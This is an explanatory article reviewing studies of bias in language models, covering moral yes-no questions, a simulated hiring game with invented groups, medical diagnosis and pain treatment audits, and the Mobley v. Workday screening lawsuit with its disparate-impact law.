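Lee and colleagues tested 13 models on 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a friend can put down a badly injured deer. The first question is whether you will tell the friend to do it. In the second, the friend is about to do it anyway, and the question is whether you will stop them. The researchers count "no" to both as omission bias. But a model that always answers "no" gives the same answers to these questions as one biased toward inaction (the first and third rows of the table), so the measure doesn't separate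 the two biases.

The omission rate ranged from 6% for GPT-4o to 55% for Gemma 3 12B, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 18%. Larger models had lower rates than smaller ones in the same family. Llama 3.1's rate, for example, fell from 49% at 8 billion parameters to 11% at 70 billion. GPT-4o answered "yes" to both questions in 9% of pairs, more than its 6% omission rate, so it showed no sign of favouring inaction. Asking eight of the models to reason step by step cut their average omission rate from 30% to 14%, but raised the share of pairs with two "yes" answers from 6% to 14%. Asking them to give a tentative answer and then argue against it raised the omission rate to 40%.

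A model that answers "no" to a yes-or-no question may favour the word "no", the option printed last, or rejecting whatever the question proposes. To separate these tendencies, Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, gave ten recent models 20 dilemmas, swapping "approve" with "oppose", reversing the order of the options and replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B.

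Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91 when "yes" was printed first, on a scale where −1 means always answering "no" and 0 means no preference. A preference for the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this and a preference for the second option for −0.21, so the score would be −0.49 with "no" printed first. With neutral labels, the model had no clear preference for agreeing or disagreeing.

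GPT-5.6 Luna looked almost unbiased on yes-or-no questions, but with neutral labels it was biased towards agreeing with whatever the question proposed, by 0.42 on the same scale. Either a bias towards the word "no" cancels this out in yes-or-no questions, or the bias towards agreeing appears only with neutral labels.

Reasoning weakened some of these effects but didn't remove them all. These effects were largest in dilemmas where the model rated the two options similarly, much as a name matters most for applicants near the cutoff. When the models stated their decisions in their own words and another model classified them, the results agreed well with those ratings (median correlation of 0.87). An employer or hospital could do the same instead of requiring a one-word answer. Huang didn't aim to compare the models with people, and Lee and colleagues tested only models, so neither study shows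 whether newer models are still more biased than people.

### Forty hires from four invented groups

*Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how models treat different groups of people. It used invented groups so that the models would start with no stereotypes about them.

The experiment used a game adapted from one that psychologists had designed for people. The player recommends applicants for 40 jobs in a fictional town whose residents come from four villages, called Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. Each round has one vacancy and one applicant from each village. The player knows only each applicant's village, picks one applicant, and immediately learns whether the hire succeeded, earning a point if it did. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the player doesn't know this.

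The jobs come in four types, based on how competent and how warm people think the workers are. People rate doctors and professors high on both, and janitors and cashiers low on both. They see lawyers and bankers as competent but not warm, and childcare aides and receptionists as warm but less competent.

Groups can end up in different jobs even though they are equally able:

1. The first vacancy is for a doctor. The player has nothing to go on and happens to pick the Tufa applicant, who succeeds, as nine in ten would.
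2. The next is for a professor. The Tufa have one success in a similar job and the other groups have no record, so the player picks the Tufa applicant again.
3. For a janitor, a different type of job, the player tries a Weki. That works too, so the player keeps choosing Wekis for similar jobs.
4. The records grow. The chance that the first five Tufa hires all succeed is 59% (0.9⁵), and a single failure still leaves a good record. The player never finds out that a Weki would have been an equally good doctor, because no Weki gets the chance.

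An early failure has the opposite effect, since a group that fails at its first attempt may never get another.

The sorting doesn't lower the player's average score, which is 36 points under every strategy, but it disadvantages the Wekis who never become doctors. The instructions also encourage sorting a little, since they list the four types of job on separate lines and mention that jobs may require different skills.

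### Measuring the sorting

The stratification index measures how narrowly each group's hires are concentrated. If pⱼ is the share of a group's hires that went to job type j, the spread of those hires is their entropy,

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃ + p₄ log₂ p₄).

H is 2 if a group's hires are spread evenly over the four types and 0 if they are all in one type. The index is 2 minus the average H of the groups, averaged over repeated games. A group with seven of its ten hires in one type and one in each of the others has an H of 1.36, so it scores 0.64.

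The last column of this table converts each score into the share of a group's hires that would be in one type of job if the rest were spread evenly.

| Player | Stratification index | Equivalent share in one type of job |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 | 53% |
| People | 0.84 | 76% |
| Leading models, average | 1.39 | 90% |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 | 98% |

Random assignment scores above zero because ten or so hires per group seldom spread evenly by chance. A group hired only once gets the maximum score of 2, so the index can also rise when a player rarely hires some groups.

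The human figure comes from 200 people, and each model played 30 games with each style of prompt. Every leading model sorted the groups more than people did, though Qwen 2.5 72B came close at 0.89 when it reasoned before answering. The index is calculated within each game, so a model doesn't score higher by playing every game alike. The models' greater uniformity therefore can't explain their stronger sorting, though it might explain GPT-4o's judgements of faces.

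### Where the pairings came from

The models' pairings of groups with jobs varied a great deal between games, which suggests that the pairings mostly formed during each game. If they had come from the training text, the same group should have ended up in the same jobs each time. Wu and colleagues measured how much a group's jobs differed between games, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The average was 0.52 for the models and 0.47 for people. If every group went entirely into one type of job, chosen at random in each game, the figure would be 0.75.

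The researchers also offered five of the models one vacancy at a time with no history, 400 times for each style of prompt, and calculated the index for the combined answers. The scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.23. Some models probably did start with weak associations between the invented names and the jobs, because chance would produce a score of only about 0.02 with 400 hires spread evenly over the groups. The researchers regard the scores as showing no initial association because they are below the random score of 0.25, but that random score applies to 40 hires.

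Claude Sonnet 4 without reasoning had the highest initial score, and its pairings varied least between games (0.30). By the end of a full game its index was 1.79. It seems to have begun with a slight lean that repeated success turned into almost complete sorting. Some of o3's pairings may have recurred too, because its variation was 0.48, and random pairing would give about 0.7 for a model that sorted as completely as o3 did.

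Counting how often "Tufa" appears near "doctor" in the training text would not predict these choices. A model could match that text exactly on its first decision and still be far more biased by its fortieth. Nearly all the tests described so far look at isolated decisions, so they would miss this increase.

Training text matters more with real groups than with invented ones. When the researchers used the labels White, Black, Hispanic and Asian, with jobs stereotypically linked to each, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted groups into jobs about as strongly as they had with invented groups (1.21 to 1.52). But the pairings varied much less between games (0.14 to 0.30), so they came mostly from existing associations. A model might use a stereotype to choose who gets the first chance at a job, and that person's success might then keep others from getting a chance.

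### Why newer models sorted more

In each model family, newer and larger versions sorted the groups more. Claude Sonnet 4's index without reasoning was over eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku. Yet newer and larger models do better on BBQ, and models with better BBQ scores tended to sort more.

These results don't contradict each other, because BBQ penalises a model for judging people by their group without evidence, whereas the game supplies misleading evidence. Wu and colleagues suggest that better models draw more precise conclusions from past results and so repeat their successes more consistently. The older models weren't necessarily fairer, since Claude 3 Haiku's score must have been about 0.22 or less, roughly what random choices would produce.

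The researchers also gave the groups real differences, with success rates from 75% to 90% depending on the job. After 40 rounds, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash named the best group for a job only 26% of the time, barely better than guessing, and 80 rounds didn't help. This is weaker evidence of poor exploration than it seems, because 40 hires spread over four groups and four types of job leave only two or three for each combination. Reliably telling a 90% success rate from a 75% one takes about a hundred hires at each rate.

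### What reduced the sorting

Asking the models to reason before choosing lowered the index only slightly in most cases, although reasoning had removed most of the amplification of opinions learned in post-training. Raising the temperature to 1.5 made no significant difference for three of the four models tested and left the fourth, Qwen 2.5 72B, with an index of 0.91. This would be expected if the models were already nearly certain, because a choice with a probability of 99.9% still has a probability of 99% at that temperature.

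Lowering the success rate to 10% helped more, because a player who keeps failing has a reason to try someone else. But Llama 4 Maverick still scored 1.23 without reasoning, and 0.31 with it.

Giving more information about the applicants also lowered the index. In a version about resettling refugees, adding each person's age and education lowered it by 0.70 on average, and adding hair colour and the shape of a tattoo lowered it by 0.42. Real applications contain much more than a group name, so the original game probably exaggerates how strongly a model would sort real applicants.

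Telling the models to be fair, or that the town valued diversity, worked only some of the time. The most effective change was a bonus for variety, worth

1 / (1 + number of people from the same group already hired for that type of job).

A bonus gives the player one extra point for the first Tufa hired for a type of job, half a point for the second and a third of a point for the third. With this bonus, almost every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash spread the groups across jobs more evenly than random assignment would, and more evenly than people offered the same bonus. The bonus changes the goal rather than the model's judgement, because it rewards the player for rotating among groups. When the researchers made each group better at a particular type of job, the bonus reduced the number of successful hires.

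### Whether the habit itself is learned

The pairings of groups and jobs were mostly new, but the models may already have had the habit of repeating what worked. Text contains many examples of people who stick with a choice that worked or judge a group by the first member they meet. Wu and colleagues cite earlier studies, with no social groups involved, in which models choosing among options with unknown rewards fixated on the first one that gave a reward. So it seems likely that the models brought a general habit to the game and that chance determined which groups it favoured.

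If so, the training text could still be the source of the bias, but counting words near the names of groups would be the wrong way to look for it. The models should instead be compared with how often people in the text repeat a successful choice rather than try something else, which the experiment didn't measure. The closest available comparison is with the people who played the game, and they repeated their choices less than the models did.

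A researcher could test this directly by training each copy of a model on records of the game with a different known rate of players repeating a successful choice, much as Liu and colleagues did with mixtures of opinion. If a copy trained on players who repeat 60% of the time repeated 90% of the time with new groups and new jobs, it would have amplified the habit in its training text.

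## Medical judgements and the frequency of diseases in text

Some diseases are more common in some groups than in others, and official statistics record the differences. A researcher can therefore compare a model with two baselines: how often its training text mentions a disease near a group's name, and how often people in that group have the disease. Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Cross-Care* and found that models matched neither baseline well.

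Other studies tested how models' associations with groups affect their output. GPT-4 exaggerated some real differences between groups when it invented patients, and some of its diagnoses changed when researchers changed only the patient's race or gender. In a 2026 test of pain treatment, newer models treated the groups almost alike.

### Diseases and groups in the Pile

Chen and colleagues listed keywords for 89 diseases, six racial or ethnic groups and three genders. They counted how often a disease and a group appeared within 250 tokens of each other in the Pile. For 15 of the diseases, they also found comparable American rates in official health statistics. The figures for diabetes below exclude Pacific Islanders.

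| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Indigenous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions near diabetes in the Pile | 129,358 | 73,293 | 24,370 | 28,723 | 13,062 |
| People with diabetes, per 10,000 | 860 | 1,310 | 1,320 | 1,140 | 2,350 |

White people had the most mentions for 87 of the 89 diseases. Indigenous people had very few, although they had the highest rate for ten of the 15 diseases with official figures.

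The two rows aren't directly comparable, because the counts don't adjust for the size of each group. A text that mentioned every American with diabetes exactly once would still mention white people most, since there are more of them.

Comparing two diseases avoids this problem. For every 100 mentions of white people, the Pile has 57 mentions of Black people near diabetes and 66 near heart attacks. In the official figures, Black people's rate is 52% higher than white people's for diabetes but 26% lower for heart attacks. So the relative pattern in the text seems to be the reverse of the official one. The counts are crude, though, because they include phrases such as "white blood cells", which the researchers couldn't filter out of such a large corpus.

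### Where the models followed the text

The researchers used ten sentence templates, such as "[disease] patients are usually [group]", to measure which groups a model associates with each disease. They scored each sentence by the probability the model assigned to it, averaged the scores over the templates and ranked the groups for each disease. The cleanest test uses Pythia and Mamba, two families of models trained only on the Pile.

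These models ranked Pacific Islanders last, matching the Pile's counts. They usually ranked Black or white people first, the two groups with the most mentions, but often not the one of the two that the text mentioned more. They also ranked Hispanic people second from last for almost every disease, while in the text Indigenous people were second from last for 86 of the 89. Men had the most mentions for 59 diseases, and larger models generally followed this pattern less closely than smaller ones.

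The models' rankings had almost no correlation with actual disease rates. They usually agreed somewhat better with the text, especially for gender, but agreement between rankings can't show that the models amplified the text's bias.

I suspect that the rankings depend more on the names of the groups than on the diseases. Llama 3 70B, which was not one of the Pile-trained models, put Asian people first for all 89 diseases in English. It seems unlikely to have learned this separately for asthma, deafness and every other disease. The word "Asian" probably scores high in these sentences whatever the disease. Subtracting each group's average score across all diseases would remove this effect and show, for example, whether a model links Asian people with hepatitis B more than with other diseases.

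The language of the prompt affected the rankings more than tuning did. In English, the base version of Llama 2 70B ranked Black people first for 70 of the 89 diseases, compared with 65 for a version trained with SFT, 54 for one trained with DPO, 60 for one further pretrained on medical text and 86 for the chat version, which used RLHF. All five versions ranked Black people first for all 89 diseases in Spanish, and white people first for all 89 in Chinese and French.

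Tuning had a larger effect on gender. The published correlations imply that, in English, Llama 2's base version correctly identified which sex had the higher rate for three of the 15 diseases, and the chat version for ten. Always answering "men" would have been right for nine. In Chinese, the base version put men first for 88 of the 89 diseases, while the chat version put non-binary people first for 88, which medical knowledge can't easily explain.

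*Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) gives more direct evidence that the choice of training text affects decisions. Models trained on a medical corpus had different biases in prescribing opioids from models trained on general web pages. Those trained on the medical corpus overprescribed for Native American and Middle Eastern patients and underprescribed for elderly patients. But a difference between models doesn't show that any of them was more biased than its own training text.

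### GPT-4's invented patients

Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, had GPT-4 write descriptions of patients for teaching medical students. They chose 18 diseases, generated 1,000 patients for each and compared the results with published estimates of who has these diseases in the United States.

The clearest exaggeration was for sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs. GPT-4 described the patient as Black 966 times out of 1,000 and as a Black woman 810 times. Black people and women do have a higher risk of sarcoidosis, but GPT-4's share of Black patients was significantly higher than the real share. It also exaggerated a real difference in multiple sclerosis, making 96% of the patients women. For COVID-19 and colon cancer, which affect men and women at similar rates, most of its patients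 were men.

This is amplification relative to disease rates. GPT-4's training text may have been as skewed as its answers, since Zack and colleagues note that teaching materials already contain such biases, but they couldn't count the patients in that text to check.

Decoding probably explains only a small part of the result. The researchers used a temperature of 0.7, which makes the most likely output even more frequent. If the model picked the patient's race in a single random draw, removing this effect would lower the 97% to about 91%. The researchers also found that varying the temperature from 0 to 1 made no substantial difference.

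Asking GPT-4 to consider how common the disease was in each group did little to fix the problem. When asked to avoid bias, it generated too many women and Black patients for every disease, whatever the real rates. The later reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 also often stereotyped the patients they generated.

### When a group's disease rate should matter

Equal treatment was a natural baseline in the résumé audits because a name is no evidence of how well somebody can do a job, but a patient's demographic group can be evidence about a disease. If 13.1% of Black Americans and 8.6% of white Americans have diabetes, a doctor who knows nothing else should consider diabetes somewhat more likely in a Black patient. Treating the two patients identically would ignore relevant information, so a difference in a model's answers is bias only if it is larger or smaller than the evidence justifies.

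Bayes' rule gives the right size:

odds of the disease after seeing the symptoms = odds before × (how common the symptoms are with the disease / how common they are without it).

Suppose a disease affects 30 in 10,000 people in one group and 10 in 10,000 people outside it, and the group makes up a tenth of the population. Suppose also that a patient has symptoms that are 100 times as common in people with the disease as in people without it.

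For a patient outside the group, the starting odds are 10 to 9,990. Multiplying them by 100 gives odds of about 0.10, or a probability of 9%. For a patient in the group, the starting odds are 30 to 9,970, and the same multiplication gives a probability of 23%. The group's higher rate should therefore raise the probability by 14 percentage points.

If a model makes members of the group 75% of the patients it invents with this disease, it triples their correct share. That share is 25%, because a tenth of the population with three times the rate of other people has a quarter of the cases. A 75% share implies a rate 27 times as high as other people's.

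| Illustrative example | Correct | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Group's disease rate, compared with everyone else's | 3 times | 27 times |
| Group's share of all patients with the disease | 25% | 75% |
| Probability of disease, patient in the group | 23% | 74% |
| Probability of disease, patient outside the group | 9% | 9% |

If the model used the same association for diagnosis, it would raise the probability by 65 points. A paired audit would find a difference between the two patients, but it would also find one in a model that applied Bayes' rule perfectly.

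The difference between the correct probabilities shrinks as the evidence gets stronger. If a biopsy brought the combined evidence to 10,000 to 1, the correct probabilities would be 97% and 91%. A model that still gave very different answers after a clear test result would be hard to defend.

A group's recorded disease rate may be the wrong number to use, even if the arithmetic is right. If doctors miss a disease more often in one group, official statistics will understate how common it is in that group, and a model that follows the statistics will help doctors keep missing it. Race may also stand in for something a doctor could ask about directly, such as where a patient has lived or whom they have had contact with, and it should count for much less once the doctor knows the answer.

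A difference in disease rates can be a reason to test for one disease before another, but it doesn't justify giving someone less relief for the same pain. Zack and colleagues say more work is needed on how far models should consider demographics in diagnosis.

### Diagnoses, tests and referrals

One way to avoid the problem is to choose cases in which group membership shouldn't matter. Zack and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 19 teaching cases for which experts' lists of likely diagnoses would be the same for every group, so the baseline was equal treatment. They changed only the patient's race and gender, and in seven of the cases this significantly affected where GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis.

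In one case, a sexually active teenager had a sore throat caused by mononucleosis. GPT-4 ranked mononucleosis first for every white patient, but for only 84% of Black men and 64% of Hispanic and Asian men. For the remaining patients, it ranked gonorrhoea of the throat first. Some sexually transmitted infections may be more common in some of these groups, and a small difference in probability can change which of two similarly likely diagnoses comes first. But GPT-4 wasn't consistently better at identifying diseases in the groups where they were more common, which suggests that it wasn't applying disease rates properly.

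The result was less worrying in another case, where the patients had shortness of breath. GPT-4 ranked panic and anxiety higher for women than for men (an average rank of 7.5 versus 8.6), but it still ranked the correct diagnosis, a blood clot in the lung, first on average.

GPT-4's test recommendations also differed by race and gender. Across the 19 cases, it suggested advanced imaging, such as a CT or MRI scan, 34% of the time for Black patients and 43% for white patients. In a separate heart case, it rated a stress test highly important for 58% of women and 71% of men. Cardiologists who judged the same case showed no significant gender difference for the stress test, though they favoured men for angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. GPT-4 also rated angiography slightly higher for men.

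GPT-4 did not always follow the familiar pattern of bias. When asked whether patients were exaggerating their pain, it gave its highest agreement rating for white men (3.84 on a five-point scale) and its lowest for Black women (2.24). *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a 2025 review, reports that another study found no significant difference in GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy between racial groups.

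Omar, Soffer and colleagues ran a much larger test, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million outputs. Mount Sinai's account of the study, *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, reports that the models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients described as high-income, and no further tests more often for those described as low-income. A patient's income doesn't change which tests they need, though it may affect which tests they can afford.

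According to the summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models also recommended urgent care, invasive procedures and mental-health assessments more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. These patients may benefit from being seen sooner, but an unnecessary procedure carries risks, and an unnecessary psychiatric referral can distract from a physical illness.

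The largest reported effect was for some LGBTQIA+ patients, for whom the models recommended mental-health assessments about six to seven times as often as the baseline, though accounts of that baseline differ. Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reports a comparison with what was clinically indicated, whereas the later summary describes one with other groups. The study's two baselines were physicians' decisions and the same cases without any identifying details, so it did not compare the models with their training text. The absolute effect is also unclear, because the same ratio could mean an increase from 1% of patients to 6% or 7%, or from 10% to 60% or 70%.

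### Pain treatment by newer models

Pain management is a useful test of bias because doctors treat patients' pain unequally. In one group of American emergency patients with similar pain scores, 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid. Young and Matthews (2026) cite this result in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* and test 17 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for similar differences.

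The researchers used six new cases and 50 that a clinician had written for an older test called Q-Pain. Each patient was a Black, white, Hispanic or Asian man or woman, which the prompt either stated or implied through a name. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided on treatment. The prompt left out the patient's own pain rating because two of the four models tried in a pilot had copied it every time.

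None of the 1,386 comparisons with a white man was significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the whole study. On the Q-Pain cases, no difference in pain ratings exceeded 0.17 points. A less strict correction, applied within each model, left six significant differences, all favouring Black patients. For example, DeepSeek with reasoning offered opioids to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to white men.

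This looks like an improvement, since Q-Pain found significant differences between groups in GPT-2 and GPT-3. However, the evidence is weaker for opioids than for pain ratings, because nine of the 17 model set-ups tested on Q-Pain offered the white man an opioid at least 95% of the time, so other groups could hardly be offered one more often. The study also used one style of prompt and required a short, structured answer, so the results may not apply to a long conversation with a patient.

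The choice of model affected treatment far more than the patient's identity did. The white man received the high dose in 6% of one model's answers and 93% of another's. Turning on reasoning also changed the treatment more than it changed any gap between groups. With reasoning on, DeepSeek rated pain higher but offered opioids less often.

Models also change their answers when nothing about the patient changes. Young and Matthews found that giving the patient a new identity altered an answer only slightly more often than asking the same question again. In their earlier audit of emergency triage, changing the patient's gender altered between 9.9% and 43.8% of five models' decisions. But another study they cite found that medical models changed between 2.5% and 23.7% of their decisions when researchers repeated the same prompt, so some of the apparent gender effect may be random variation.

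Details other than race and sex can mislead a model. Young and Matthews also describe a triage audit that checked models' decisions against what later happened to the patients. Race, language and insurance status caused no harmful changes in priority, but a history of psychiatric illness, homelessness or drug use did.

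## The Workday lawsuit and the use of models in decisions about people

Most of the audits of hiring and medicine used invented applicants and patients. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in federal court in San Francisco, real applicants allege that screening software kept them out of jobs. Workday sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations. As of early December 2026, no court has decided whether its software discriminates, but rulings so far allow applicants to sue the software company as well as the employers that use its products.

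### The applicants and the software

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening tools and that all of them turned him down. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), some rejections allegedly came within hours. His résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and the plaintiffs argue this could have indicated his race. Other applicants have since joined the suit, which now also alleges sex discrimination.

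Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the three features in dispute. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says two companies built the features and each employer decides whether to turn them on.

It isn't clear that any of the three is a language model. Workday's *Candidate Skills Match* (2023), a guide for customers, mentions only "machine learning algorithms", which could mean a language model or something much simpler, so findings about language models may not apply to Workday's software. The guide also says the score ignores an applicant's total years of experience. That removes one obvious sign of age, but older and younger applicants may list different skills, and comparing skills could still disadvantage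 one group.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people worse because of a protected trait such as race, sex or age, as when an employer turns down applicants because they are Black. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but puts a protected group at a disadvantage, even if nobody intended it. For example, an employer that turns down everyone with a gap in their work history may be liable for disparate impact, because illness and disability cause many such gaps.

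*Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms* explains that a disparate impact case can have three steps. First, the applicant has to identify a specific practice and show that it has a statistically significant effect on a protected group. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. If that defence succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would meet its needs without the same effect.

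A paired audit comes closest to testing for disparate treatment because it isolates the effect of group membership. Researchers test for disparate impact differently, by comparing how often real applicants from each group succeed.

### The rulings so far

In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim that Workday discriminated on purpose but allowed the disparate impact claims to proceed, the legal blog Labor and Employment Law Insights reports. One question was whether employment discrimination laws cover a software company. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court found that Workday wasn't an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But it could be an agent of the employers, because they had plausibly delegated to it some of their work of rejecting and advancing applicants.

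In May 2025, Judge Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 or over to pursue their age discrimination claims collectively. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) treats the software's effect on older applicants as a question common to all of them, even if employers weigh its recommendations differently.

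On 22 June 2026, Lin ruled that the plaintiffs could also sue under California's anti-discrimination law, even if they lived and applied for jobs in other states, because Workday allegedly runs its screening from California. Under this law, Workday is liable for its own conduct whether or not its customers are liable for theirs, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Lin also allowed a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities through indirect signs such as gaps in employment, Claims Journal reports in *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs hadn't followed the procedure for adding it. In July, she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling on the age claims, according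 to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

In September, the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger groups of applicants. In November, Workday opposed this and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. The hearing on both requests is on 9 March 2027.

Workday denies that its tools discriminate, and argues there is no evidence that they ever scored most of the people in the age group. It also says applicants report the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. I don't find this comparison very informative, since people who join a lawsuit about rejections will mostly report rejections whatever software the employer used. A more serious problem for the plaintiffs is that the data they obtained contain no ages. Workday says their expert therefore didn't analyse age, and declined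 to give an opinion on what caused the rejections.

### The four-fifths rule

American regulators use a rule of thumb for disparate impact called the four-fifths rule. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, define it using the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. A ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation if the difference is also statistically significant.

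Suppose a model calls back 50% of applicants with white names and 47% of those with Black names. The impact ratio is 0.47 / 0.50, or 0.94, so the model passes the four-fifths rule. It would fail only if the rate for Black names dropped below 40%.

But if the applicants differ only in their names, three in every hundred Black applicants miss out on a callback because of their names. That could still be unlawful disparate treatment, because rejecting someone for being Black is unlawful however many other people get callbacks. A plaintiff would generally have to show that the discrimination was intentional, though, and it is unclear how a court would apply that requirement to a model.

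The rule would also miss the discrimination that Kline and colleagues found among real employers, where the impact ratio for Black names was 0.92. It is especially lenient when software accepts nearly everyone. A model that accepts 99% of one group and 80% of another has a ratio of 0.81 and passes, although it rejects the second group 20 times as often.

### From a small lean to an unequal outcome

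Screening software usually gives each applicant a score or label, and the employer decides what to do with it. The effect of a bias in the scores depends heavily on where the employer sets the cutoff. Suppose two groups are equally qualified and their scores follow a bell curve, but the model lowers one group's scores by a tenth of a standard deviation.

| Share of the favoured group above the cutoff | Share of the other group | Impact ratio |
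|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 0.92 |
| 10% | 8.4% | 0.84 |
| 1% | 0.76% | 0.76 |

The same model passes the four-fifths rule at the first two cutoffs and fails it at the third, so a vendor can't show once, for all its customers, that a model has no disparate impact. The ratio is lowest at the strictest cutoff, where a disparity is also hardest to prove. It would take about 12,000 applicants from each group to show that the difference between selection rates of 1% and 0.76% wasn't due to chance.

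A recruiter who looks at the applications could correct the bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people do this by having 528 people screen résumés with or without AI recommendations. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, people chose white and non-white applicants equally often when they had no AI or a neutral one. When the AI moderately favoured one group, they followed its preference, whichever group that was. When the AI was severely biased, they chose its preferred candidates about 90% of the time, so their decisions were only slightly less biased than the recommendations.

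So the recommendations produced a racial bias that the reviewers didn't show on their own. Recruiters have more at stake than people in an experiment, and they may resist a recommendation more when another candidate is clearly better. But the result suggests that reviewers would also follow the newer models' preference for women or Black names.

### One model, many employers

An applicant rejected unfairly by one employer can usually try another, but this helps less if both use the same model. Suppose ten employers each choose between the same two equally good candidates, with a 60% chance of picking the first. If they decide independently, the second candidate has a 0.6% chance (0.6¹⁰) of losing all ten times. If they all use one model that favors the first candidate 60 to 40, with greedy decoding, the second candidate loses every time.

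*Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same or similar systems. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) describes the case of Kyle Behm, whom one firm after another rejected. Behm eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had seemingly detected his mental health condition. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) extends the concern to systems that only share components. This matters for language models because companies can build many different products on one base model.

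Bommasani and colleagues provide the best data on real applicants. They analysed about 4.2 million applications made between 2018 and 2022 to 156 employers that used pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants through online games. For each job, pymetrics trained a classifier, not a language model, to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current workers from random people in its database by how they played the games.

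Among people who applied for four jobs, the software recommended rejecting 10% for all four. Among those who applied for ten, it recommended rejecting 4% for all ten. On average, it recommended rejecting 41.8% of applications. If every application had independently had that same chance of rejection, the figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%.

Independence is a demanding standard, however, because even ten recruiters who never spoke to each other would tend to reject the same weak applicants. Bommasani and colleagues answer this by citing an experiment by Kline and colleagues in which the rejections did look independent. But that experiment used invented résumés designed to be equally appealing, so employers had few differences in quality to agree on. The pymetrics figures show that rejections cluster, but not how much of the clustering comes from employers sharing a vendor.

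When the researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. But people don't apply for every job. In a more realistic simulation, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough. A recommendation also only passes an applicant on to a human recruiter.

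### How well the safeguards work

Masking names prevents a model from responding to them, but other signs of an applicant's group remain, such as a college, a gap in employment or a dialect. Even the pymetrics software, which used no résumés and whose maker tried to remove bias from every model, still had an adverse impact on Black applicants for about 11% of the jobs under the four-fifths rule.

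An audit that pooled all jobs would have missed this, because pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones overall, a ratio of 0.90. Similarly, if software recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, the overall rates for men and women could still be equal. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend measuring each job separately. This requires demographic data, which employers often lack. About 62% of the applicants in the study's data didn't report belonging to any of the four racial groups studied. Missing ages pose the same problem in the Workday case.

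An audit should also include the cutoff and the recruiters' final choices, because both can change the effect of the model's scores. Comparing candidates in both orders corrects for order effects but does not remove any preference for a group.

Telling a model not to discriminate helps somewhat. In *Discrimination by LLMs*, Huijzer and Chen (2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on 70 requests, such as loan and job applications, in English and Dutch. They varied each person's age, gender and background, and measured the probability of a "yes". Under the ordinary instructions, both models favoured women, younger people and African Americans. When the English prompt stated these traits, GPT-4o's odds of saying yes were about 1.26 times as high for a 25-year-old as for a 65-year-old, which would raise a 50% chance to 56%.

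The researchers then tried adding several instructions, such as one stating that age, name and ethnicity must not affect the answer and one warning of the consequences for people's lives. The most effective instruction narrowed the gap between the most and least favoured groups by 27% on average, which would still leave a gap of ten percentage points at more than seven. In English, all the instructions reduced GPT-4o's bias, but not all of them reduced GPT-3.5's, so an employer would have to test an instruction on the model it uses.

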